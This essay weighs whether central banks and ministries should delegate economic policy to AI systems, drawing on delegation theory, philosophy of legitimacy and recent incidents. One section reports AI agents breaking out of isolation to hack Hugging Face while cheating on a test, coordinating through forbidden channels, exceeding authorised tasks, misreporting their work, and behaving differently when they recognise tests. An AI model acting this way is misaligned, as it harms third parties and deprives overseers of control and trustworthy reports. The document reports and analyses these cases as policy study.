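Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, objected that central bankers do not try to push unemployment below its sustainable level. If he is right, the second part of the loss formula should be (u − 5)², and keeping the promise gives a loss of zero. The argument is therefore more persuasive about politicians who want a boom before an election than about the Fed's present committee.

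### A central banker who disagrees with society

Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different solution in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Society can appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a person has less reason to break the promise, so people expect lower inflation. But this central banker will also do less to protect jobs when the economy suffers a shock.

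Both effects appear when the example includes shocks that typically push unemployment up or down by 2 points after people have formed their expectations. Society gives unemployment a weight of 1. The table shows what happens when central bankers choose policy using other weights, with the loss always measured using society's weight.

| Central banker's weight on unemployment | Average inflation | Average loss to society |
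|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 11.6 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 7.6 |
| 0 | 2.0% | 8.0 |

A central banker who cares half as much about unemployment as society does serves society better than one who shares its preferences exactly. One who ignores unemployment altogether keeps average inflation at the target but leaves workers exposed to every shock.

This complicates the usual goal of *alignment*, which is to match the aims an AI system acts on to the aims of those it acts for. A perfect match is not always best, but in Rogoff's model society gains from a mismatch only because it chooses the difference deliberately, in the right direction and by a limited amount. With a weight of 2, the central banker differs from society in the wrong direction, and the loss rises to 11.6.

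### Competence against different aims

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ a little from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like. Delegation theory, a branch of economics, studies when that person's better information outweighs the difference in aims.

Suppose there is a right interest rate that nobody knows for certain, and the loss is the squared distance from it. A human committee typically misses by 1 percentage point, too high as often as too low, so its error variance and expected loss are both 1. An AI system has an error variance of 0.36, which means a typical miss of 0.6 points, but its aims also pull its choice b points away from the right rate:

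expected loss = 0.36 + b²

The expected loss from delegating is 0.61 if b is 0.5, so society should delegate, but it rises to 1.17 if b is 0.9, and then the committee should keep the decision. The two options have the same expected loss when b is 0.8, so the system's greater accuracy makes up for a fairly large difference in aims.

A known bias need not matter. If people know that the system always aims 0.9 points too high, they can subtract 0.9 from its choice and reduce the expected loss to 0.36, assuming the system does not raise its proposals in anticipation. But people can correct only for the average bias. If b is equally likely to be 0.9 or −0.9, the average is zero and no correction helps, because subtracting 0.9 would remove the bias in one case and double it in the other.

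Rare, large biases matter most. Suppose b is zero 99 percent of the time and 10 otherwise. This adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the expected loss, bringing it to 1.36, so the committee should keep the decision even though the system is usually much better. Testing may not reveal the bias. If it appeared at random in one decision in 100, the system would have a 37 percent chance of making 100 decisions without showing it, and the Fed takes more than 12 years to make that many at scheduled meetings. Estimating how likely such a bias is requires evidence about AI systems' aims, which accuracy scores do not provide.

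This result depends on squaring the errors, which makes one error of 10 points as bad as 100 errors of 1 point. If harm grew only in proportion to the error, and ordinary errors followed a bell curve, the committee's average loss would be about 0.8 and the system's about 0.57, including the rare disaster, so society should delegate. Squaring is probably more accurate for economic policy, since a very large mistake can set off bank failures that a small one would not. But people also make rare, large mistakes, so the comparison is unfair if the committee's error variance of 1 comes only from calm years and leaves out decisions like that of October 1931.

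### Trust in everything or in one task

In older models of delegation, people know the agent's bias. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) examine the more realistic case in which people are unsure of both the agent's aims and its beliefs.

They find that a person must be extremely confident in an agent to be willing to delegate every possible decision to it. Even when their aims are the same, she must have "total trust" in the agent's beliefs. This means that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must come to expect the same, whatever the quantity or amount. A finance minister who trusts a system's inflation forecasts but doubts its view of bank failures does not meet this condition. If their aims may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences once she learns what it believes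 and values, which requires near-perfect alignment. The conditions are so strict because a single disagreement breaks them. If she knows what the agent believes and values and would still prefer to rescue a bank that it prefers to let fail, she should not delegate that choice.

Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a woman thinks the chance of rain is 50 percent and will soon be offered a bet on it. The agent will say either 60 or 40 percent, and she is certain that it will rain in the first case and stay dry in the second. Letting the agent choose is never worse than relying on her own 50 percent, whatever the terms of the bet. But she will do better still if she can see its forecast before she bets, because she can read 60 as 100 and 40 as zero. Any accurate forecaster whose probabilities are too cautious is likewise more useful as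 an adviser than as a decision-maker.

In another example, Bob has better information than Alice but unreliable aims. A box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice knows only this, so if she decides, she opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can rule out one wrong value before choosing whether to open it for her, but he overvalues the contents by 4 half the time and undervalues them by 3 the other half. Over the 12 equally likely cases, his choices earn Alice an average of 1.92, so she should decide for herself. The paper reaches the same conclusion but leaves out two of Bob's gains, so it overstates the gap.

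Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, the decisions and options available to it. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same aims and beliefs, but Alice can use only three boxes while Bob can also use two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns an average of 0.67 and Bob earns 1.9. Similarly, a system that monitored payments every minute might be able to stop a bank run before a committee knew about it, but it might also have harmful options that no committee has.

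The paper's scoring is not always reliable. Two of its worked examples count avoided losses as gains, so an agent who turns down many terrible bets can score very well while earning nothing. Under the method, Alice should pay Bob $50 to decide whether to open a box in one of these examples. By the paper's own rule for when Bob opens it, she would lose about $27 on average if she always paid him and about $2 if she paid only when he opened the box, but nothing if she left it closed. The point about reach still holds, because comparing average earnings in the five-box example gives the same answer.

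The paper suggests that people could learn from experience when to delegate, but that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise. A government can try out an AI system on thousands of small tax queries and compare the results with its staff's, but it cannot learn by letting the system handle a series of banking crises.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Officials who keep the final say must still decide how to use advice from a system that is more accurate than they are. Lange (2025) compares two approaches in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Under *preemption*, the system's answer replaces the user's own reasons for believing something. On a *total evidence* view, the user adds the answer to those reasons. The argument for preemption is that if the system is right more often than the user, moving its answer towards the user's opinion will usually make it worse.

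The interest-rate example shows when that is true. Suppose the AI system has no bias, so its error variance is 0.36, compared with the committee's 1. The table shows what happens if the committee mixes the system's answer with its own.

| Relationship between their errors | Best weight on the committee's view | Error variance with that weight | Error variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
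| Independent | 26% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 0% | 0.36 | 0.52 |

If the committee's errors are independent of the system's, a mixture of their views beats the system alone, even though the committee is much less accurate. If the correlation is 0.6, the committee should ignore its own view. A committee that relies on the same data and news as the system may therefore have little to add, while one that has just heard in confidence from a failing bank's directors may have a great deal to add. An equal mixture barely improves on the system when the errors are independent, and is much worse than the system when the correlation is 0.6.

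Lange prefers the total evidence view, but his practical rule is close to preemption with exceptions. Under it, users should defer to a proven system unless the question is outside the area where it has proved reliable, it shows signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence the system probably did not consider. For example, a central bank using this rule would not have to defer to a system with a good record on quarterly inflation when deciding whether to rescue a bank.

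The exception for new evidence is the easiest to abuse, because professionals often think a case is exceptional when it is not. As a safeguard, Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. If a committee member thinks the forecast overlooks a coming strike, the staff can add the strike and see whether the forecast changes. Similarly, Raz argues that people should depart from any authority's directive only in clear cases, since reconsidering it every time would defeat its purpose.

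Lange also worries that users will wrongly assume the system has considered everything they know, and that experts who always defer to it will lose the skill to notice its mistakes. He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. That is less true of recent forecasting systems, which give probabilities and written reasons, but GPT-5 also gave a detailed explanation for its mistaken output forecast.

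Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference. Some tools for reading medical scans come close, because they do one narrow job, have gone through rigorous clinical testing, and let doctors question odd results. An AI system that forecasts next quarter's inflation could build a comparable record within several years, but one that advises on bank rescues could not, because crises are too rare.

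## Can an AI be relied on to pursue the aims it is given?

A central bank could not learn from an AI system's forecasting record, even a perfect one, what results the system will use its forecasts to bring about. An accurate system correctly predicts what each option would lead to, but it is aligned only if it then picks the outcome it was given as its aim. If it is accurate but not aligned, its accuracy does harm, because it reaches the wrong result more reliably.

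### Meeting the measure, missing the purpose

Suppose a government scores an AI system using the same loss formula as before, with an inflation target of 2 percent and a weight of 1 on unemployment, and lets the system propose price controls.

| Proposal | Measured inflation | Unemployment above its lowest sustainable level | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the interest rate | 3.0% | 0 | 1 |
| Raise the interest rate | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
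| Hold the rate and ban price rises above 2 percent | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |

The ban gets a perfect score. But at those prices people want to buy more than firms will supply, so shops run out, customers queue and firms put cheaper ingredients in the same packet. None of this lowers the score, even though the system may have predicted the shortages correctly. This is *goal misspecification*, in which the stated goal leaves out part of what people want.

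Human governments have made the same choice. President Nixon froze most US wages and prices in August 1971, and inflation fell from about 4.5 percent to about 3 percent within a year. By the end of 1974, after the controls had ended, it was above 12 percent, though a jump in oil prices caused part of the rise.

The government could add shortages to the formula, but it would have to think of every other gap. For example, the change in statistical method that the Fed's staff expected in September 2026 would lower measured inflation by 0.2 points without changing any prices. A system scored on measured inflation would gain from proposing more such changes.

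A system can also acquire the wrong aim when the formula is right. Developers train a language model by rewarding outputs that score well, not by writing its aims in line by line, so the model may learn something that merely tended to accompany high scores. If examiners score its policy reports, for example, it may learn to write reports that examiners like, whether or not the policies work. Developers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets its reward in a way they did not intend. In one case, a program learned to keep circling a boat-racing course, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the race.

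### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Reward hacking was a main cause of the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to, and they were mostly looking for answers to the test.

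The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other through a channel they were not supposed to have. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They carried on because a public description of the test indicated that the grader would check the method as well as the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores. In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then gave the goal as a reason to continue.

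Economic policy can also include impossible tasks, such as defending an exchange rate that investors no longer believe in. A human official can report that the aim is out of reach, or resign. According to OpenAI, its agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI says the unauthorised messages began earlier, during training in May, and became more common as one of the training runs went on. Most of the evidence about the origin of the behaviour therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

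Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Yet it was better at completing complex work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stop at the limits of its authority.

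This is direct evidence that competence and alignment can move in opposite directions in a single model. It also shows that a developer can detect the problem and hold a model back. For a central bank, the inaccurate accounts would be at least as worrying as the broken limits, because a committee often has only the system's report to rely on.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In simulated security exercises, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs GPT-6 Astra carried on after being told explicitly that anything not on a list was off limits. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have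 behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

All of these cases come from hacking tests or from software agents with wide freedom to act. A program that only returns a probability of recession has far fewer ways to exceed its instructions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* nevertheless quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warning that such losses of control "could easily occur in financial markets", though he did not cite a case. The same article describes an OpenAI agent that wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

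### The case that the risk is low

Anthropic is more reassuring about its own Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The model scored better than any earlier model in the company's main alignment test, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its boundaries or take actions that are hard to reverse.

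This suggests that more capable models are not necessarily less obedient. But tests can miss rare failures, like the bias in the delegation example. A system that commits a serious breach in 1 of every 1,000 decisions would have a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. At 100 decisions a day, it would commit a serious breach about every ten days. An interest-rate committee makes only eight decisions a year, so the same rate would matter much less, unless the breaches happened mainly in crises.

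The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour, and may do so more often than researchers can detect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on which the rating is based, lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that a model's tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

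The rating was "very low" until August 2026 and has since become less favourable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two other models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in the company's security tests. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, criticised the "very low" rating of an earlier model as more confident than the evidence warranted, but did not claim that the model was unsafe.

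In four such incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. This makes the incidents weaker evidence of bad aims than OpenAI's, though a system that treats real banks as part of an exercise could do just as much damage. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. The search helps show how rare such incidents are, which lists of failures usually can't. But in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system, and Anthropic used Claude itself to review the suspicious ones.

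Outside checks have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on Anthropic's report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review. They state that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's report but agreed that the risk is low.

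A finance ministry should not rely too heavily on that agreement, because the rating concerns catastrophes. A system that is very unlikely to cause one could still skew a deficit forecast to please the minister who asked for it.

### Officials with aims of their own

Human officials do not reliably pursue the aims the law sets for them either. Some take bribes. A bank supervisor may come to share the banks' views, which economists call *regulatory capture*, or may hope for a job at one of them. A finance minister may cut taxes before an election and put off dealing with the lost revenue until afterwards.

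Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues measured a conflict of this kind in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining certain banks on a fixed schedule, so both apply the same rules to the same banks. The federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as the state supervisors did. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient. The study found no sign that state supervisors were seeking jobs in banking. They seem to have given more weight to the local economy, which a state government might consider part of their duty. Even with good data, it can be hard to tell whether an official is misaligned or serves a different public.

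An AI system has no election to win or career to protect, which removes some temptations. But those motives also help the public hold officials to account. Ferraz and Finan (2011) used audits of Brazilian local governments to show that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 percent less money than mayors who could not. An AI system cannot be voted out or imprisoned, but a government can withdraw it or demand that the developer retrain it, provided that somebody notices the fault.

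One clear advantage of AI is that a ministry can test the same system on thousands of invented crises before trusting it with a real one, which nobody can do with a prospective central bank governor. This advantage shrinks if the system recognises the tests, since it may behave better during them, though officials also behave better when they know they are being audited.

The public has dealt with human greed and ambition for centuries and has built disclosure rules, audits and courts to contain them, but it has had only a few years to learn how AI agents go wrong. Nobody has compared a well-tested AI system with an ordinary official in the same job, so it is not yet known which is more faithful to the aims of policy.

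### Many institutions, one mistake

A fault in a popular AI model is present at every institution that uses it, whereas an official's faults usually affect only one office. A shared fault can make the whole financial system less safe even when the model makes each bank safer.

Suppose each of ten banks has a 5 percent chance of badly misjudging its mortgage risks in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five make this error in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. Now suppose all ten adopt the same AI model, which has only a 2 percent chance of making the error. Each bank is safer than before, but the chance that they all fail together is 1 in 50, and a government can cope with one failed bank much more easily than with ten.

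Real cases fall between these extremes, because people's errors are correlated too. The growth forecasts of the IMF and private economists go wrong together, and before 2008 banks around the world relied on the same few rating agencies. AI would make this problem worse if it led institutions that now disagree to rely on the same few models.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) shows both the attraction and the danger of relying on AI, using experimental markets. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5 percent a round, or a share that paid an average dividend of 0.7 a round. The share was therefore worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and traders knew they would receive 14 for it at the end. People tend to produce bubbles in this game. The study compared 19 human markets with markets in which 20 copies of one language model traded with each other for 30 rounds. The table gives the typical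 distance of the price from 14 (the square root of the average squared error).

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 |
|---|---|
| People | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

Every model kept the price closer to its true value than people did. But the AI traders used less varied strategies than people, and when one copy was wrong, often no other trader corrected it. In the Gemini markets, the price fell well below 14 before recovering, although any trader could have profited by buying. With GPT-3.5, the price kept climbing and never came back down.

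Mixing the six models did not fully solve the problem. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three mixed markets, but the third had a bubble, smaller than the ones people usually produce.

The experiment did not test whether institutions that use the same model would fail together. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, and its shares had a guaranteed final price, unlike real shares. Where the true value is unknown, identical traders could agree on a wrong price for much longer.

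AI agents can also spread errors by communicating. OpenAI found that in July its agents sometimes adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent paused over whether an action was permitted, and another told it to go ahead. Asking a second copy of a model to check the first may therefore add little protection.

### Control over the system

An AI system that followed its instructions exactly would still serve whoever wrote them. When Nixon wanted easier money before the 1972 election, he had to press Fed chairman Arthur Burns, who then needed the votes of his colleagues. Someone who could change an AI system's instructions might not need to persuade anyone. Raising the weight on unemployment could be enough to turn a rate rise into a decision to hold, and an outsider who examined only the forecasts would not see the change.

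Obedience can therefore be a danger as well as a safeguard. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The tests did not concern economic policy, but a central bank would want its system to refuse a secret order to help the government win an election.

The developer has deeper control, because it shapes the model before any customer writes an instruction. If several central banks bought systems from one company, its training choices could influence interest rates in all their countries, intentionally or not. Few customers could check for that influence. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to unreleased models, training data and its own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That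 is much better than judging a model from its answers alone, but the company decides who gets access.

Even a government may struggle to get information from a developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack and alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI says that it has been open about the incident and that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

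Misalignment does the most harm when a decision cannot be undone and takes effect before anyone notices the fault. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, six days after the main break-in at Hugging Face had ended. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much those signs mattered. A central bank could correct a slightly wrong interest rate six days late, but it might not recover emergency loans to a bank that had failed in the meantime.

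People also make irreversible mistakes quickly. In September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed about €440 billion of its banks' debts overnight, and rescuing the banks eventually cost the public about €64 billion. The officials had poor information about the banks' losses, and better forecasts might have helped them. A misaligned AI with excellent information could have made the same guarantee because it was pursuing aims other than the ones it was given, and the state would have been equally bound by it.

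Delegation can become hard to reverse. After an AI system has set interest rates for ten years, many of the officials who once did the job will have retired, and their successors will never have done it. If the system then turns out to be pursuing the wrong aim, the central bank may have to take back control during a crisis, with no staff who have handled one.

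## Must people decide even if they decide worse?

Some arguments for human authority would apply even to an AI system that forecast well and faithfully pursued the aims it was given. But refusing to let such a system decide would lead to worse results, such as higher unemployment. In a country with 30 million workers, each tenth of a percentage point of unemployment amounts to 30,000 jobs. Anyone who wants people to decide anyway has to explain what the country would gain from it.

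### Self-government

The best-known argument comes from David Estlund, who asks what makes an expert the boss. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critique by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, sets out the case for expert rule that Estlund attacks: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that the answers exist or that only an elite knows them. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that those people should therefore rule.

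His reason is that power over others needs a justification they could accept. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund argues that if knowing best were enough, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct. In his view, a claim to know best justifies power only if a wide range of people who are neither crazy nor vicious could accept it, including many who are mistaken. He thinks economists would fail this test. Researchers can check whether class, race or religion distorts educated people's moral views, but a reasonable citizen could still suspect some other distortion that nobody has thought to check.

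The test would probably be harder for AI systems to pass. In the study of economic bias, most of the language models were more accurate when the evidence suited supporters of government intervention, which gives citizens who favour free markets evidence for distrusting them. A developer might correct that bias, but people could still reasonably suspect other biases.

Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right. His first point is a good objection to simple majority rule, and Estlund agrees in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people too. But democrats can instead appeal to *proceduralism*, the view that authority depends at least partly on how decisions are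 made and by whom. Many proceduralists value a vote because it gives the losers as much say as the winners.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule Over None II* (2014) that an equal say matters because people who must obey a ruler without an equal say are the ruler's social inferiors, even if the ruler governs well. This argument is weaker against rule by a machine than against rule by a king. If an AI system belonged to nobody, obeying it would not put any citizen below another. But in practice some people build the system and others instruct it, and they would have more say than everyone else.

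John Danaher makes the best-known case against rule by algorithm in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that relying on algorithms reduces their opportunities to do both. This can happen gradually and for good reasons. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each new item to wherever there is space. This wastes less room than sorting by type, but the staff can no longer find anything without the algorithm's directions. They know what the system is for but cannot check or replace what it does.

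Danaher does not think this settles the matter, because he believes legitimacy depends on results as well as procedure. A tax authority with too few staff might use an algorithm to catch evaders it would otherwise miss, and might treat minorities more fairly if the algorithm were less biased than its inspectors. He therefore doubts that people should simply resist such systems, although he is pessimistic about finding a way to keep both the benefits and human participation.

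The obvious reply to all these arguments is that unelected central bankers and judges already make binding decisions, so it is hard to see why self-government should rule out delegating decisions to a machine.

The usual defence of central banks is that elected politicians gave them their powers and can take those powers back. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes how American law keeps expert agencies under this kind of control. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants the agency to settle a major question. The agency must give its true reasons, not plausible ones invented later, and must usually invite public comment before making a rule. Courts can check that the agency did these things even if they know too little to judge the decision itself.

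Caputo proposes similar conditions for AI systems that help govern AI, and calls his analysis preliminary. Most of the conditions would suit economic policy too, but public comment would not, since a central bank that published a draft rate rise for comment would move markets immediately. Citizens would have about as much control over an AI system that met the other conditions as they have over a central bank.

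So self-government allows delegation as long as people can reverse it. This conflicts with one attraction of a machine. People would most readily believe that an AI central banker will keep inflation low if nobody could easily change its program, but that would also put it beyond democratic control. Saving 30,000 jobs seems a good enough reason to grant the power if a legislature can withdraw it next year. Otherwise the country also gives up all its later decisions, and the AI's good record so far doesn't show how much harm that might do.

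Estlund would not accept any particular number of jobs as an answer, because his test concerns what people can reasonably doubt. On his view, a large advantage would matter mainly if it became too obvious to deny. No reasonable person disputes that calculators are better than people at long division, but it would take decades of interest-rate decisions to show that one decision-maker was slightly better than another.

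### Accountability and the responsibility gap

When policy goes wrong, the public expects somebody to answer for it. Danielsson points out that a parliament can question officials about hypothetical crises before it trusts them with a real one, and can make them testify afterwards. Officials who fail can lose their jobs and reputations, and some can go to prison. None of this works on an AI system. "You can hold the AI engine to account, but it will not care," he writes. Mustacchi (2026) similarly argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that an algorithm cannot defend a decision in public or take responsibility for an error. She thinks this matters especially for central banks, which owe the public an account of their actions in exchange for their independence.

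Few decision-makers have actually been punished for economic disasters. Alan Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work, but he had already retired from the Fed. Ben Bernanke received a second term as its chair in 2010. In Iceland, where the whole banking system collapsed, a special court convicted the former prime minister Geir Haarde in 2012 of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the danger, but gave him no punishment. Irish voters were harsher on the party that had guaranteed the banks' debts, which lost almost three-quarters of its seats at the 2011 election. Elected politicians therefore face a real risk of punishment after a disaster that central bankers mostly do not.

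If central bankers lost their jobs over every honest mistake, they would have even more reason to stay close to everyone else's forecasts, which is a good reason for leniency. But a defender of human authority who accepts this leniency cannot also rely on the threat of punishment as the main difference between officials and machines.

Accountability is also partly a means to better decisions. Officials who expect questions may prepare more carefully, and voters can remove those who do badly. Officials' past performance already reflects these benefits. If an AI system still does better than officials under this pressure, marking it down for not facing it would count the same benefits twice. The remaining argument for accountability is that people harmed by a policy deserve an answer from someone who could have decided otherwise.

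One objection is that whoever chose to use the system can answer for it. A finance minister could testify about why the ministry bought it, and a governor could resign if it failed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias explained in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) why this may not be enough. People normally blame someone only if that person could have foreseen and controlled what happened, but the behaviour of a system that learns depends on its training in ways that neither its makers nor its users can fully predict. Suppose a central bank tests a system for five years, finds nothing wrong and lets it set interest rates, and then a rare fault causes a recession. The developer followed good practice, the governor relied on sensible tests, and the system itself cannot deserve blame. Millions of people suffer from a decision for which nobody seems to be responsible, which is what Matthias means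 by a *responsibility gap*.

The gap in responsibility is narrower than it looks. A governor who chooses to use a system knowing that it may fail in unforeseen ways is responsible for taking that risk. The law can also assign responsibility without blame, as when it makes the owner of a dangerous animal pay for the damage however careful the owner was. Parliament could make a minister answer for the system's decisions as a condition of using it. Human decisions can also leave nobody to blame for a recession, as when a committee follows the best available forecast and a war makes it wrong.

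A more practical worry is that officials will claim a gap where none exists. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a hospital system put administrators ahead of frontline health workers for Covid-19 vaccines. The officials in charge blamed a "very complex algorithm", which was in fact a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

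People can avoid responsibility even when they formally make every decision. Mustacchi argues that a forecast can pass from a model to a technical team and then to the policymakers, until nobody can say whose judgement it was. She would have the bank record what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limits they found, whether anyone overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. This record would deal with much of the problem, whether AI advised or decided.

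With a record like that and a named person who must answer for the system, the loss of accountability would be real but limited. A worker who lost her job could still demand an explanation from the governor who chose the system, though no person would have set the rate itself. It is hard to argue that being able to question a person who set the rate justifies losing 30,000 other people's jobs. Without those safeguards, the gap in competence would have to be much larger to justify using the system, because the public would have no way to find out why a failure happened or prevent another.

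### Reasons that citizens can contest

Accountability comes after a decision, but many philosophers think that a government also owes people reasons when it makes one. Danaher argues that taxpayers need to know more than that an algorithm picks out those most likely to be cheating. Treating citizens as equals, he says, means letting them examine and criticise the factors that the system uses, though not necessarily every line of its code. He thinks this is difficult because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may not be able to explain, and new programs run on top of older ones until nobody understands the whole.

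*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that his account of opacity is too simple. On this view, opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' duties to the public. This is useful because those rights vary from one economic decision to another. A shopkeeper facing a tax audit may have a right of appeal, which she cannot use without knowing what the authority thinks she did. Nobody can appeal against an interest rate, but people need to know the reasons for it to criticise the policy, decide how to vote and guess what the central bank will do next.

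Such reasons usually come from a committee's minutes, which are useful but incomplete. The Fed's minutes attribute most views to "several" or "a few" officials without naming them, and the Fed releases the full transcripts only after about five years. People may also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it had mattered.

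An AI system can write out its reasoning at once and at any length, so Danielsson's 2023 statement that an AI cannot explain itself is out of date. But the explanation may leave out what produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a central bank would need evidence of that before publishing an AI system's reasoning as the grounds for a decision.

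Each kind of explanation allows a different check. Staff can change one fact, such as the oil price, run the AI system again and see whether its decision changes. Nobody can rerun a committee meeting, but a parliament can ask a committee member a follow-up question, and members who disagree have a motive to expose weak points in each other's reasoning. In July 2026 the public could see from three dissenting votes that the case for holding interest rates was open to dispute. A single AI system that produced a fluent argument for holding would have given no such warning unless somebody had also asked for the opposite argument.

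Caputo thinks research into how AI systems work could eventually give people better access to a system's true reasons than they have ever had to an official's. The argument from explanation would then favour machines. At present, neither meeting minutes nor AI explanations are fully reliable, and it is unclear which are less so.

Members of the public seem willing to give up some explanation for accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. When participants were asked only about explanations, they rated them as important, especially for high-stakes decisions. In two of the studies, participants chose on a sliding scale between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but never accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high,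 even though that was also when they had most wanted explanations. The researchers acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have influenced the answers. Their cases included flu vaccines, insurance claims and standby seats on flights, but not economic policy.

Accuracy cannot replace an explanation that a person needs for an appeal. Even if a system wrongly accuses only one taxpayer in 10,000, that taxpayer must be able to show the mistake. For interest-rate decisions, a moderate gain in competence could reasonably justify a less complete explanation. Only a much larger gain could justify a misleading one, because the public would then be debating reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

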